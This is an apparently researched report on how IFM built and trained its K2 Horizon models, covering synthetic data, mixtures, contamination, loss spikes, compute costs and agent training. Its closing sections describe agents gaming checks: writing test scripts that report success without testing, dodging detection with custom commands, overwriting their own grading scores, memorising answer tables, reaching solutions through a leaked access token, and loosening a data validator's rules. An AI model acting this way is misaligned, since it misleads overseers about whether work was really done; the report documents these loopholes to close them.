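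This produced 1.1 billion texts, nearly 190 per question. Retrieval gives the teacher model facts, which should reduce fabrication, but IFM did not check the finished texts against the documents. One variant included a "factuality level" setting, so some of the texts are deliberately speculative.

### Measuring repetition

With this much text, nobody can spot repetition by reading samples. IFM measured it with a compression program called WZIP. Compression programs save space by replacing a repeated passage with a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. The measure is

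compression ratio = original size / compressed size.

The ratio rises as more documents are compressed together, because each new document can match more earlier ones. It rises slowly for ordinary web pages and code. It was clearly higher for an early version of IFM's retrieval-based texts, made without search or knobs. The final version's curve was close to the one for natural text.

This is good evidence that the teacher had stopped reusing phrases, but it doesn't show much about whether the ideas varied. A thousand texts that make the same argument in different words would also compress poorly and so look diverse. The K2 Team published this comparison only for the reasoning portion of the retrieval-based texts. The mathematics text would have been a harder test because many of its problems came from templates.

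### Does it matter that most of the text is unverified?

IFM removed only defects that ruin many tokens at once, such as endless loops and solutions that break off. It did not compare the mathematics solutions with reference answers or run the generated programs. The main exception is instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, where a simple program could verify every answer.

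The K2 Team argues that every token in pre-training is a separate training example. If a document contains "2 + 2 = 5", the "5" is a bad example, but the tokens around it are still good ones. The 250 million problems and 800B tokens from Qwen3 imply an average solution of at least 3,200 tokens. If only a five-token final answer is wrong, the error makes up less than 0.2% of the document. Discarding such documents would waste the correct tokens and remove hard problems more often than easy ones.

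Fine-tuning experiments support much of this. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) trained small models only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. These models did better on MATH, a set of competition problems, than models trained on correct solutions written by people. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) had one model attempt each problem 16 times, then fine-tuned other models on either the correct or the incorrect attempts. Training on the incorrect attempts gave most of the improvement that training on the correct ones did, in science and programming as well as mathematics.

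Training on correct solutions can still work much better. Chandra and colleagues also used Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The three models they trained on correct solutions scored 34–38%, while those trained on incorrect ones scored 16–21%. The result for agent tasks is similar but weaker. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), removing failed attempts made almost no difference on simpler tasks (56.4 versus 56.0) and helped somewhat on harder ones (55.4 versus 53.2), although the margins of error are more than 2 points.

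The 0.2% figure also applies only if the mistake comes at the end. If a solver misreads the problem in the second line, every later step may be correct algebra for the wrong problem. Chandra and colleagues cite Havrilla and Iyer, who found that language models are robust to many isolated errors but sensitive to even a few that corrupt all the following steps. IFM's rewriting makes this worse, because a flawed Qwen3 solution could reappear in a study guide and in a conversation.

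A more serious problem is that the K2 Team treats errors as random noise. Random errors tend to cancel out because they differ from one another, but a single teacher may make the same kind of error repeatedly. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the effect of both kinds of error by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, an 86M model gave it 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule, the model gave it 48.8%, showing no preference for the correct solution. Models of up to 3B parameters showed the same contrast.

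Half of Krestnikov's solutions were wrong, presumably a far higher share than in IFM's data. He also found that when errors are consistent, their frequency matters most, so K2 Horizon should learn the right method wherever GPT-OSS-120B usually applies it. The risk is that it learns errors on topics where GPT-OSS-120B usually makes the same mistake and web text seldom corrects it. Qwen3's solutions offer some protection in mathematics, but the programming data and the retrieval-based texts have no second teacher model.

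*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) makes a broader case for checking, arguing that training on synthetic text can keep scaling only if something verifies the text. The concern is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that the danger is greatest when this happens over many generations with no fresh human text, but IFM mixed its synthetic text with a great deal of human writing. Checking also has drawbacks. According to *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), tests written by language models have substantial blind spots, and strict filtering can throw out valid but unusual programs.

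Nearly all the direct evidence comes from fine-tuning, and errors may matter less in pre-training. Akter and colleagues found that variety and quantity mattered most in pre-training and quality mattered most in fine-tuning, but their large dataset and their high-quality one differed in many ways besides correctness. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that filtering web text matters less as computing power grows, but its experiments did not cover synthetic text. On balance, keeping flawed solutions in pre-training looks reasonable for teaching a model to reason, but less safe for teaching it facts.

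The K2 Team's own evidence is that its models are good at mathematics. That shows unverified text can work, but not that it works as well as verified text would. To find out, someone would have to pre-train at least three models that differ only in their synthetic mathematics:

- one on all the solutions;
- one on only those whose answers match a reference answer;
- one on a random selection as large as the second set, to separate the effect of removing errors from the effect of having less text.

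The researchers could train a fourth model on data that replaces each wrong solution with a correct one to the same problem, which would keep the hard problems in. They should test every model before and after the same fine-tuning, because Akter and colleagues found that high-quality pre-training data sometimes showed its benefit only after fine-tuning. They should also check whether the first model repeats its teacher's particular mistakes more often than the others. IFM could run this experiment fairly easily because it has reference answers for at least 8.1 million of the problems.

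### How IFM chose the mixture

IFM considered three mixtures of the same sources. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, and SFT-style text consists mostly of instructions and answers.)

| Share of tokens, in percent | Web-heavy | Math-heavy | SFT-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| Source code | 13.4 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Synthetic programming text | 11.6 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Mathematics | 12.7 | 23.9 | 20.0 |
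| SFT-style text | 4.1 | 8.6 | 13.1 |
| Texts based on retrieved documents | 16.4 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| Multilingual text | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The team first trained a 1.5B model on each mixture. The SFT-heavy mixture scored highest, averaging 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, and the web-heavy one scored lowest, at 36.6. The SFT-heavy model led at every checkpoint the team tested.

IFM suspected that the ranking would change in larger models trained for longer. Training full-size models on all three mixtures would have been far too expensive, so IFM predicted their scores in two stages.

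In the first stage, the team trained 33 small models on each mixture, with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 59B tokens. It measured how well each one predicted various held-out texts, such as web pages or code, using

bits per byte = log₂(perplexity) / (bytes per token).

Dividing by the bytes per token makes losses comparable between models with different tokenizers. For each mixture and each type of text, the team then fitted a curve relating this loss to the number of parameters and training tokens, and extended the curve to predict the loss of models with 3.6B, 7.0B and 31.2B parameters trained on 20T tokens.

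The second stage predicted benchmark scores from losses. Using losses and scores from earlier experiments with models of up to 7B parameters, the team fitted a formula for each benchmark. Its inputs were the model's losses on ten types of text and its loss on its own answers to the benchmark's questions. A model with a high loss on its own answers probably does not know the material. The team then put the extended losses from the first stage into these formulas to get the predicted scores.

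At 31.2B, the predicted order was reversed, with the web-heavy mixture scoring 57.4, the math-heavy one 56.7 and the SFT-heavy one 55.1. The web-heavy mixture was ahead on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, and the math-heavy one on the two competition mathematics tests. IFM chose the web-heavy mixture, then moved about four percentage points of it from web text to mathematics and other languages. The flagship had already begun training on an earlier mixture, so IFM adjusted its second phase so that its training data overall would match the other models'.

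IFM never trained a large model on either of the losing mixtures, so nobody knows whether the prediction was right. It was also a very long extrapolation, since the largest target model had about 20 times as many parameters and about 340 times as many training tokens as the largest model in the first stage.

The K2 Team predicts that the web-heavy mixture will lead the SFT-heavy one by 2.2 points at 3.6B and by 2.3 at both 7.0B and 31.2B. Because the lead hardly grows, these predictions don't support the team's explanation that web text helps more as models get larger. The reversal must come mostly from the longer training, from the jump in size between 1.5B and 3.6B, or from an error in the method. The team could have narrowed down the cause by using the method to predict the scores of the 1.5B models, whose real order it knew, but it reports no such check.

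Other research gives mixed support for overruling a small experiment. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 sets of training data and found that ranking them with small models picked the better set for a 1B model about 80% of the time. None of eight methods based on extrapolated curves did better with the same amount of compute. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that the ranking of mixtures hardly changed between 83M and 1.6B models when judged on the same text. However, *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small experiments become unreliable when a mixture has to serve mathematics and code as well as general text. The training settings may sometimes be the cause, since *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small models ranked mixtures much more reliably with a lower learning rate. All of these studies used far fewer than 20T tokens.

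A simpler argument for IFM's choice, which does not depend on the forecast, is that IFM had only about 0.75T tokens of SFT-style text. The SFT-heavy mixture would have needed 13.1% of 20T tokens, or 2.6T, so the model would have trained on the same text three or four times. The web-heavy mixture needed little more than one pass. A small model trained on 59B tokens would not have needed to repeat any of this text, so small experiments could not have revealed the effect of repetition.

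The predicted gap between the best and worst mixtures is also small, at about two points, and the K2 Team believes that new and more varied data helped more than adjusting the proportions. Outsiders can run the 13 benchmarks on the checkpoints from the end of pre-training to test whether the predicted scores were about right for the mixture IFM used, but this would not show whether another mixture would have done better.

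### Removing test questions

IFM searched the corpus for questions from 208 benchmarks, using a modified version of a tool from Ai2. The tool finds runs of eight tokens that a document shares with a test question, then extends each match as far as it goes. Rare phrases add more to the overlap score than common ones, and short questions need a closer match. IFM deleted every document that scored at least 0.85.

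IFM removed 88,625 documents this way. That figure excludes another 8,462 contaminated documents in two datasets it had not finished cleaning. Contamination affected at most 0.026% of documents in any dataset. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 85% of the matches, while GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025 had none.

IFM deleted matches for only 18 of the benchmarks. Only one of those, GPQA Diamond, is among the nine measures in the comparison of the 36B-A4B and 32B models above. The lack of filtering for the other eight matters less for agent tests like Terminal-Bench than for question-and-answer tests like Humanity's Last Exam.

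More importantly, the search misses paraphrased and translated questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that the post-training data of Ai2's OLMo 3 contained reworded equivalents of every question in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and of 76% of the test problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Fine-tuning on such equivalents at realistic rates raised scores by 10–11 points, even on questions from the same benchmark that had no equivalent in the training data. The gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks, so they reflect familiarity with the test more than general skill.

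K2 Horizon's corpus may well have the same problem, because IFM had models write hundreds of millions of programming tasks and reword huge numbers of mathematics solutions. If a test question got into the 250 million problems, the search could delete the original solution but miss the study guide based on it. Anyone can now search the published text for such cases. Until someone does, K2 Horizon's scores on older mathematics and programming tests are less trustworthy than its scores on tests written after its training data.

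## How did the training runs go, and what would repeating them cost?

IFM finished all six pre-training runs, but the flagship's was unstable and had to go back to an earlier point 40 times. The K2 Team does not give the number of GPUs or GPU-hours in its account of pre-training. A rough estimate for the flagship is 1.5 million GPU-hours, which an outsider could rent for about $5–10 million. The dense 32B model needed about twice as much computation as the flagship, although it has less than a tenth as many parameters.

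### Choosing the settings

The right learning rate depends on the size of the model. In trials on small dense models, the K2 Team found that the best rate fell with the square root of the number of active parameters, so a model four times as large should train at half the rate. The final rates for all six models are within about 20% of

peak learning rate = 0.0008 / √(active parameters in billions).

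For the 32B model this gives 0.00014, and IFM used 0.00015.

Using active instead of total parameters in the learning rate formula matters most for the flagship. IFM used a rate of 0.00014, whereas total parameters would have given about 0.00004. The evidence for this choice is thin for a 375B model. It comes from six-layer models with 4 to 128 experts, two of them active for each token. The best rate showed no trend as the number of experts grew, but it varied threefold, and the batch size and length of training varied too. The flagship was the least stable of the six K2 Horizon models, and the K2 Team reports no trial of a lower rate at that size.

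IFM first planned batches of 67 million tokens for the flagship, close to what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. In small trials, halving the batch lowered the final training loss by 3–5%. The loss on held-out text, the better test, fell by 1.1% and 0.4% at two model widths and rose by 0.1% at a third. IFM chose the smaller batch of 34 million tokens.

Another setting, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the effect of old updates fades. The share of the run over which an update persists is roughly

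timescale = 1 / (learning rate × weight decay × number of steps).

For the 7B model, this timescale is 1 / (0.0003 × 0.06 × 1,100,000), or about 5% of the run. The K2 Team wanted shorter timescales for models with more training tokens per parameter. It could still use the same weight decay for all four models that share a corpus, because smaller models have higher learning rates, which already shorten their timescales.

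### Averaging checkpoints

Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, as IFM did for K2-V2, because large steps late in training make the weights jump around a good solution without settling on it. For K2 Horizon, IFM lowered the rate during pre-training only for the 0.9B model. It kept the others at their peak rate to the end and then averaged the weights of the last few checkpoints, so that the jumps partly cancelled out.

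One advantage of averaging checkpoints is that IFM did not have to fix the length of the run in advance. *WSM* (2025) describes a theoretical link between averaging checkpoints and lowering the learning rate, and reports better benchmark results from averaging. In its experiments, the most important choice was how much of training the average covered. IFM's average covered about 1% of the run for the flagship, the 3.7B and the 7B, and 2.3% for the 32B and 36B-A4B.

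IFM still lowered the learning rate in the first stage of mid-training, raising it back to its peak and then reducing it steadily to a tenth of that. This may have undone some of the effect of averaging, and the K2 Team does not compare the result with a run that skipped it.

### Extending the context window

The table shows the flagship's four mid-training stages, with its scores in percent at the end of each. The four next-largest models went through the same stages with almost the same numbers of tokens.

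| Stage | Passage length | Tokens | Learning rate | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32K | 1.09T | 0.00014, falling to 0.000014 | 89.1 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| 2 | 128K | 0.50T | 0.000014 | 89.1 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| 3 | 512K | 0.12T | 0.000014 | 89.3 | 78.1 | 91.9 |
| 4 | 512K | 0.20T | 0.000014 | 89.5 | 84.9 | 92.5 |

Training on long passages takes more compute per token because attention compares each token with every earlier one. IFM therefore used 512K-token passages for only about a sixth of the mid-training tokens. The flagship's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed during mid-training, but its scores in science and competition mathematics rose a great deal. Those gains probably came more from the new data, which included worked reasoning and agent trajectories, than from the longer passages.

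The K2 Team tested the models on long texts with RULER, a set of tasks such as finding a fact hidden in a long text. After stage 3, the flagship scored 98.4% on texts of 4K tokens and 90.7% at 128K. The 7B model's score fell much further, from 95.5% to 76.9%. The tests stopped at 128K, a quarter of the context window, so they don't show how well either model handles longer texts. Training on 512K passages also seems to have slightly weakened the flagship at shorter lengths, since its score at 64K fell from 95.2% to 94.2% during stage 3.

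### Four models with nearly the same loss curve

Larger models reach a lower loss, so their raw loss curves don't line up. For the four models trained on the shared corpus, the K2 Team divided each model's loss by its final value and plotted the result against the share of training completed. The curves nearly coincided, even though one of the models is sparse and the largest dense one has more than eight times as many parameters as the smallest.

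Researchers call this "collapse". *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) first described it in small models. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then found it in language models of up to 3.9B parameters, provided the models had the same learning-rate schedule, timescale and number of tokens per parameter. Meta's Llama 2 models differed in timescale and tokens per parameter, and their curves did not collapse.

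Collapse helps reveal problems, because a run that deviates from the shared curve probably has a fault. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a 1.8B model, a numerical error made the run deviate from the curve well before the loss itself began to rise.

IFM's four models share a schedule but do not meet the other two conditions. The 32B model had about 680 training tokens per active parameter, and the 3.7B had about 5,800. Their timescales were 10% and 4% of the run, respectively. Based on the results of Bergsma and colleagues, the 3.7B model's curve would be expected to drop earlier and then flatten out. Either collapse is more general than they thought, or IFM's comparison is too coarse to show the difference.

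The second explanation seems more likely. Dividing by the final loss forces every curve to end at 1, and after so many tokens most of each curve is nearly flat, so the curves stay within a few percent of 1 for most of their length and cannot differ by much there. The flagship was not part of the comparison, but its loss was also nearly flat, falling only from 1.01 to 0.98 over the last 190,000 steps of pre-training.

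*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* uses a more sensitive method, which subtracts an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach before dividing. If the loss falls from 1.1 to 1.0 and the floor is 0.9, plain division gives a curve that falls from 1.1 to 1. Subtracting the floor first gives one that falls from 2 to 1, which makes any disagreement ten times as large. Outsiders could try this on IFM's published logs. They could also compare the benchmark scores in those logs, since *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports that such scores can collapse too.

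The match is still reassuring about the four runs, because if IFM had set one model's learning rate badly wrong, that model's curve would probably have stood out.

### Loss spikes

To decide what counts as a loss spike, the K2 Team measures how unusual each step's loss is with

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation).

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance between the loss and its recent median, where "recent" means the last 1% of the run. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

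The test is sensitive. In one example, the loss was 1.07 instead of the usual 0.89, which gave a z of about 15, so a rise of only about 0.06 would have counted as a spike. Many spikes are harmless, and half of those that remained in the flagship's first phase lasted four steps or fewer.

Some loss spikes can ruin a run. At step 84,114, the flagship's loss began to climb from about 0.9 to 5.4, and it stayed above 2 for 151 steps. IFM went back to step 82,001 and repeated that stretch of training without a spike. The K2 Team calls this a rollback, and uses "restart" for resuming from the latest checkpoint. IFM saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but later deleted all but, usually, one every 5,000 steps.

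| Run | Spike episodes kept | Spike episodes discarded | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B-A4B | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

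The discarded episodes happened in stretches of training that IFM abandoned when it went back to an earlier point, so they never affected the final model. They make up 69% of the episodes in the flagship's first phase and 35% in its second. IFM changed the data and reset the optimizer between the phases, and either change might explain why the second was more stable.

The 7B model had almost as many rollbacks per step as the flagship's second phase, but more per token (about 2.0 per trillion compared with 1.4) because the flagship's batches were larger. The flagship's first phase had the highest rate on both measures, with 4.1 rollbacks per trillion tokens.

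### The stretch that kept failing

The flagship's worst trouble came near the end of its first phase, when restarts from step 199,500 kept failing at almost the same point. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. IFM resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got the run past the new spikes.

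This suggests that a combination of particular text and particular weights caused the spike, rather than the text alone. If the rerun from step 196,000 used the same batches in the same order, it trained on the same text without a spike. Starting further back gave rounding differences more time to change the weights before the model reached the difficult batches.

The repeated failures also inflate the 69% figure, because the K2 Team counts a spike each time it recurs. If most of the forty-odd attempts from step 200,500 ended in a spike, this stretch produced about a quarter of the 184 discarded episodes.

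The repetition happened because a program handled most restarts and had no limit on how often it could return to the same checkpoint. Every 30 minutes it checked the recent losses, and it restarted the run if ten in a row were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. The K2 Team left out a limit on purpose, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer to choose a better starting point. More than forty attempts is a long wait for that decision, since each one could have run for up to half an hour before the next check.

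### Could IFM have predicted or avoided the spikes?

The K2 Team found that the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch pushes the weights to change, gave almost no warning of a spike. When the norm was one standard deviation higher than usual over the previous ten steps (on a logarithmic scale), the odds of a spike nearly doubled, but the norm 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference. The higher norm in the last ten steps may just be the start of the spike itself.

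The constant learning rate probably made late spikes more common. For the five models with a constant rate, fairly close to 40% of spikes came in the first 40% of training, as expected if spikes were spread evenly. The 0.9B model, whose rate fell over time, had 91% of its spikes in that period. *K2-V2* reports that the vast majority of spikes also came early in another model with a falling rate. That model had the same peak rate as the 32B model, so a higher peak cannot explain the difference between those two. But the models also differ in data and other settings, and no experiment isolates the effect of the learning rate schedule.

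Spikes of this severity can be avoided. According to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025), Moonshot reported "zero loss spike" while pre-training Kimi K2, a larger model, on 15.5T tokens. Moonshot used a new optimizer, MuonClip, designed to prevent instability, whereas IFM used the standard AdamW. Kimi K2's training run might still have had some spikes by IFM's sensitive definition.

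Mid-training went much more smoothly. IFM had to roll the flagship back only three times, by at most 1,249 steps, and restarted it from the latest checkpoint another 30 times.

### Estimating the computation

For pre-training alone, the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

- 375B: 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- 32B: 6 × 32.2 billion × 21.9 trillion ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations

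The 32B model took about twice as much compute because it used 37% more parameters per token and trained on 45% more tokens. K2-V2, with 70B parameters and 12.25T tokens, took even more, about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. IFM's largest model therefore took far less compute to pre-train than K2-V2.

Pre-training all six models took about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Epoch AI, which tracks the computation behind notable models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations, about twelve times that total, in February 2025.

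The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens in attention. This work matters little in pre-training, where *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts it at about 2% for another model, but it can matter a great deal in mid-training. If a single document filled a 512K passage, the flagship's attention would need about eight times as many operations as the rule counts. The rule's estimate of 0.27 × 10²⁴ operations for the flagship's mid-training is therefore probably too low.

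### From operations to GPU-hours and dollars

IFM trained the models on servers with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs each. Training needs much more memory than running a finished model. If IFM stored the flagship's weights and the optimizer's two running averages as 32-bit numbers, these alone took up about 4.6 TB, roughly the combined GPU memory of four servers. IFM split each layer across the eight GPUs of a server, where connections are fastest, and spread the rest of the load across servers.

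Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format that IFM used for most of the computation. That figure assumes a shortcut for matrices with many zeros, and ordinary training gets at most half of it, about 989 trillion. GPUs also spend much of their time waiting for data. The estimates below assume that they reach 40% of that lower peak, so one GPU-hour provides

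0.4 × 989 trillion × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The prices come from Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026), which lists rates from $3.49 to $6.87 per GPU-hour.

| Model | Operations (10²⁴) | H200 GPU-hours, estimated | Rental cost, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.03 | 19,000 | $0.07–0.13 million |
| 3.7B | 0.50 | 350,000 | $1.2–2.4 million |
| 7B | 0.91 | 640,000 | $2.2–4.4 million |
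| 36B-A4B | 0.61 | 430,000 | $1.5–3.0 million |
| 375B-A23B | 2.1 | 1.5 million | $5.2–10 million |
| 32B | 4.2 | 3.0 million | $10–20 million |
| All six | 8.4 | 5.9 million | $21–41 million |

At this rate, 1,000 GPUs would need about two months to pre-train the flagship.

The 40% figure is the weakest assumption. *Beam Model Technical Report* measured only 18–21% on newer Nvidia chips, and at 20% every figure in the last two columns would double. Sparse models also tend to use GPUs less efficiently than dense ones, because tokens must travel between GPUs to reach their experts. The real gap between the 32B and the flagship may therefore be less than twofold. The 36B-A4B model nearly matches the 32B for about a seventh of the estimated cost, but its real saving may also be smaller.

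Prices are less of a problem. The H100 is an older GPU with the same peak speed as the H200 but less memory. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for it and $2.74 for actual transactions. A large customer would probably pay less than the list price for H200s too. These prices don't show what IFM spent, since it may have had access to its cluster on different terms.

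The table covers one pass through pre-training and leaves out mid-training, post-training, small-scale trials and everything IFM discarded. By the same estimate, the flagship's deepest single rollback discarded about 14,000 GPU-hours of work, or about 1% of the run. Even developers that publish their GPU-hours normally make such omissions. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 H200 GPU-hours for the training that led to its released model, but excludes tests, retries and abandoned runs.

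Someone repeating the work would spend less on trials, because IFM has published its settings, and would not have to generate most of the synthetic text. They would still need to budget for rollbacks. Most research groups could afford to pre-train only the 0.9B model of the six.

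## How were the models trained to work as agents?

IFM trained the flagship to work as an agent in three steps. It first added agent trajectories to the mid-training data. It then used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies of the model and merged them into one. Finally, it fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations from newer teacher models. Fine-tuning brought the largest gain on most of the benchmarks that IFM ran after each step. IFM did not use reinforcement learning on the 32B and 36B-A4B models.

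### Agent data from the start of mid-training

*Kimi K2* (Moonshot's Kimi Team, 2025) describes synthesizing agent data on a large scale as part of post-training. IFM introduced such data earlier, from the start of mid-training.

Agent trajectories suit mid-training for three reasons. Lengthening the context window requires long texts whose later parts depend on earlier ones. Agent sessions have this structure, since a command run at step 80 may depend on a file read at step 5. Mid-training also has room for far more data than fine-tuning (1.9T tokens versus 0.33T for the flagship). Finally, reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, because in IFM's version the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score.

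For mid-training and post-training together, IFM gathered 106 million documents and trajectories, or 1.17T tokens. These sets make up a little over half of that:

| Material | Number | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a single long document | 6.5 million | 211B |
| Pull requests with the developer's reasoning added | 14.6 million | 181B |
| Research conversations using a search engine | 1.8 million | 116B |
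| Attempts at coding tasks based on pull requests | 2.3 million | 70B |
| Office work with files, including the writing of some tasks | 650,000 | 52B |
| Tasks on live websites | 45,000 | 1.5B |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B generated the long-document questions and both sets based on pull requests. For fine-tuning, IFM relied mainly on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the newly released Kimi K3, which the K2 Team says improved the model.

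IFM did not check whether most of this material was correct. The K2 Team argues that even a failed attempt can show useful behavior, such as exploring a project, planning, and recovering from errors. The team trained the models on nearly all the trajectories and repeated the correct ones at the end.

IFM was much stricter about format, after its first mid-training runs produced a model that often called tools that did not exist. In some of the training data, agents had used tools that had not been declared in the conversation. IFM now runs every conversation through a validator, which rejects any that contain undeclared tools, endless loops or leftovers from the teacher model. One such leftover, a reference to a "desired oververbosity" level that nobody had asked for, appeared in 9.2% of the examples in one snapshot.

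In one trajectory, the agent repeated the same empty action 819 times, but the trajectory passed every check because the agent wrote new reasoning each time. IFM caught it by testing whether the terminal's output ever changed. IFM also uses coding agents to process its data, and the easiest way for an agent to get a rejected dataset accepted is to loosen the validator's rules. The validator file therefore begins with an instruction to agents not to change its rules unless the user types the word ALOHOMORA.

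### From a pull request to training data

IFM made several kinds of training data from pull requests, including reasoning documents, coding tasks and environments for reinforcement learning. The K2 Team prints the record of one such pull request, from a small game apparently written for a hackathon in 2024. It is titled "Fix: qol" (presumably "quality of life") and changes eight files in six commits, fixing some of the game's behavior and adding sound effects. One edited line adds the sounds to the inputs of a function that seems to check whether the player has reached a new level.

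A pull request contains the finished code but little of the thinking behind it. IFM showed Qwen3.5-397B the discussion, the original files and the changes, and asked it to write a task description, the developer's thoughts before each change, and a closing summary. A program then placed this text around the real code to make a reasoning document. For the game, the document might start with a request for sound effects, show the battle code, explain why the level check needs the sounds, and then show the edited line.

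The model writing the thoughts in these documents has already seen the change, so its reasoning tends to lead straight to the right edit, whereas a real developer might try other things first. The documents can teach a model what a sensible change looks like, but they are less useful for teaching it to recover from a bad one.

**A coding task.** GPT-OSS-120B rewrote the pull request as an assignment with one of five levels of hints. For the game, the shortest version might be just "add sound effects to battles", while the most detailed would name the files and outline the design. Large changes usually came with more hints, because IFM did not check the solutions and wanted to avoid tasks so hard that most attempts would be wrong. Qwen3.5-397B then attempted each task with real tools, so these trajectories do include mistakes and dead ends.

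These trajectories taught the model to look for every project in "/workspace", which cut its pass rate by 40% when the project was elsewhere and the task did not say where. IFM varied the folder and added a step in which the agent checks which folder it is in.

To serve as an environment for reinforcement learning, a project must run and have meaningful tests, because a program has to judge each attempt. IFM excluded, among others, projects with fewer than six GitHub stars and pull requests with descriptions under 100 characters, so the hackathon game may well not have qualified. For each pull request that qualified, an agent based on Qwen3.5-397B installed the software and wrote a script to test solutions. IFM accepted an environment only if the script failed on the original code and passed with the developers' real change.

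About 64,000 environments passed validation. IFM then had a model attempt the tasks and had a language model check for problems such as missing packages. It rated 38,000 environments as high quality.

The K2 Team says it used these 38,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, but none of the flagship's five experts specialized in software projects. The flagship probably benefited from the tasks mainly through fine-tuning, because IFM also used such tasks to collect demonstrations.

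### Tests that agents could fool

In early runs, the agent building the environments often wrote scripts that reported success without running any tests. IFM's two-part check should catch a script that always passes, because that script would also pass on the original code. The check misses a script that only looks for the files in the developers' change. Such a script gives the right result on both versions IFM tried, but it might reject a correct solution that uses different files and accept a wrong one that uses the same files.

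IFM added automatic searches for these tricks, but agents got around them with custom commands. IFM then had a language model read each script and a record of what happened when it ran.

IFM found other loopholes in a set of 9,220 science tasks. Agents had administrator rights in the container where the grading program later ran, so an agent could write its own score in advance or leave a process running to change it. IFM restricted these rights, and later audits found no more loopholes of this kind. Some graders tested so few cases that a table of 25 memorized answers earned full marks. In a separate mistake, IFM gave its sandboxes a GitHub access token that also opened its private repositories, where agents could find solutions to their tasks.

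A grader can also reject every correct answer if it contains the same mistake as the reference solution, which makes the task look very hard. Such shared mistakes were the leading cause of false zero scores among the science tasks. IFM now checks the expected answer independently by substituting it into the original problem.

### How the advisor helps without giving the answer away

A recorded attempt is normally only as good as the model that made it, but IFM found several ways around this limit. For long-document questions, the teacher answers from only a few short passages. IFM then replaces the passages with the whole document, so the student has to find the relevant parts in up to 512K tokens. For long coding sessions, a teacher handles a project's pull requests one at a time in fresh sessions, which IFM then joins into a single conversation.

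For the hardest tasks, IFM used an advisor, a second language model that can see the reference solution and the hidden tests. It works as follows:

1. The model attempting the task, called the solver, drafts its next step. The advisor reviews the draft if it would end the task and, in some settings, also at regular intervals.
2. The advisor either accepts the draft or writes a hint. The hint can mention only facts that the solver could already see.
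3. The hint becomes the opening of the solver's next piece of reasoning. It is in the first person and ends with an open question. If more work is needed, the solver temporarily loses the option to submit.
4. The solver writes a new step. Only this version goes into the trajectory, with the hint appearing as the solver's own thought.

Suppose the solver has added sounds to the game's battles but forgotten the enemy's attacks. The advisor could not quote the hidden test that fails, but it could write something like "I've only run a battle in which the player attacks, so I don't yet know what happens when..." and leave the solver to find the problem.

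*Better than Your Teacher* describes a similar method called LEAP, in which a teacher with privileged information gives feedback to an agent during training. Small models trained this way outperformed GPT-4o, a stronger teacher. The method depended on balancing the privileged information against what the student could realistically do without it. IFM's rule that hints use only visible facts serves this purpose, but a hint's timing still gives information away. The advisor mostly raises doubts when the work is wrong, and the trained model will not have that signal.

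IFM first ran the solver alone on 168,990 tasks, and it solved 91,466 of them (54.1%). Rerunning the 77,524 failures with the advisor solved another 31,954, raising the share of tasks with at least one successful trajectory to 73.0%.

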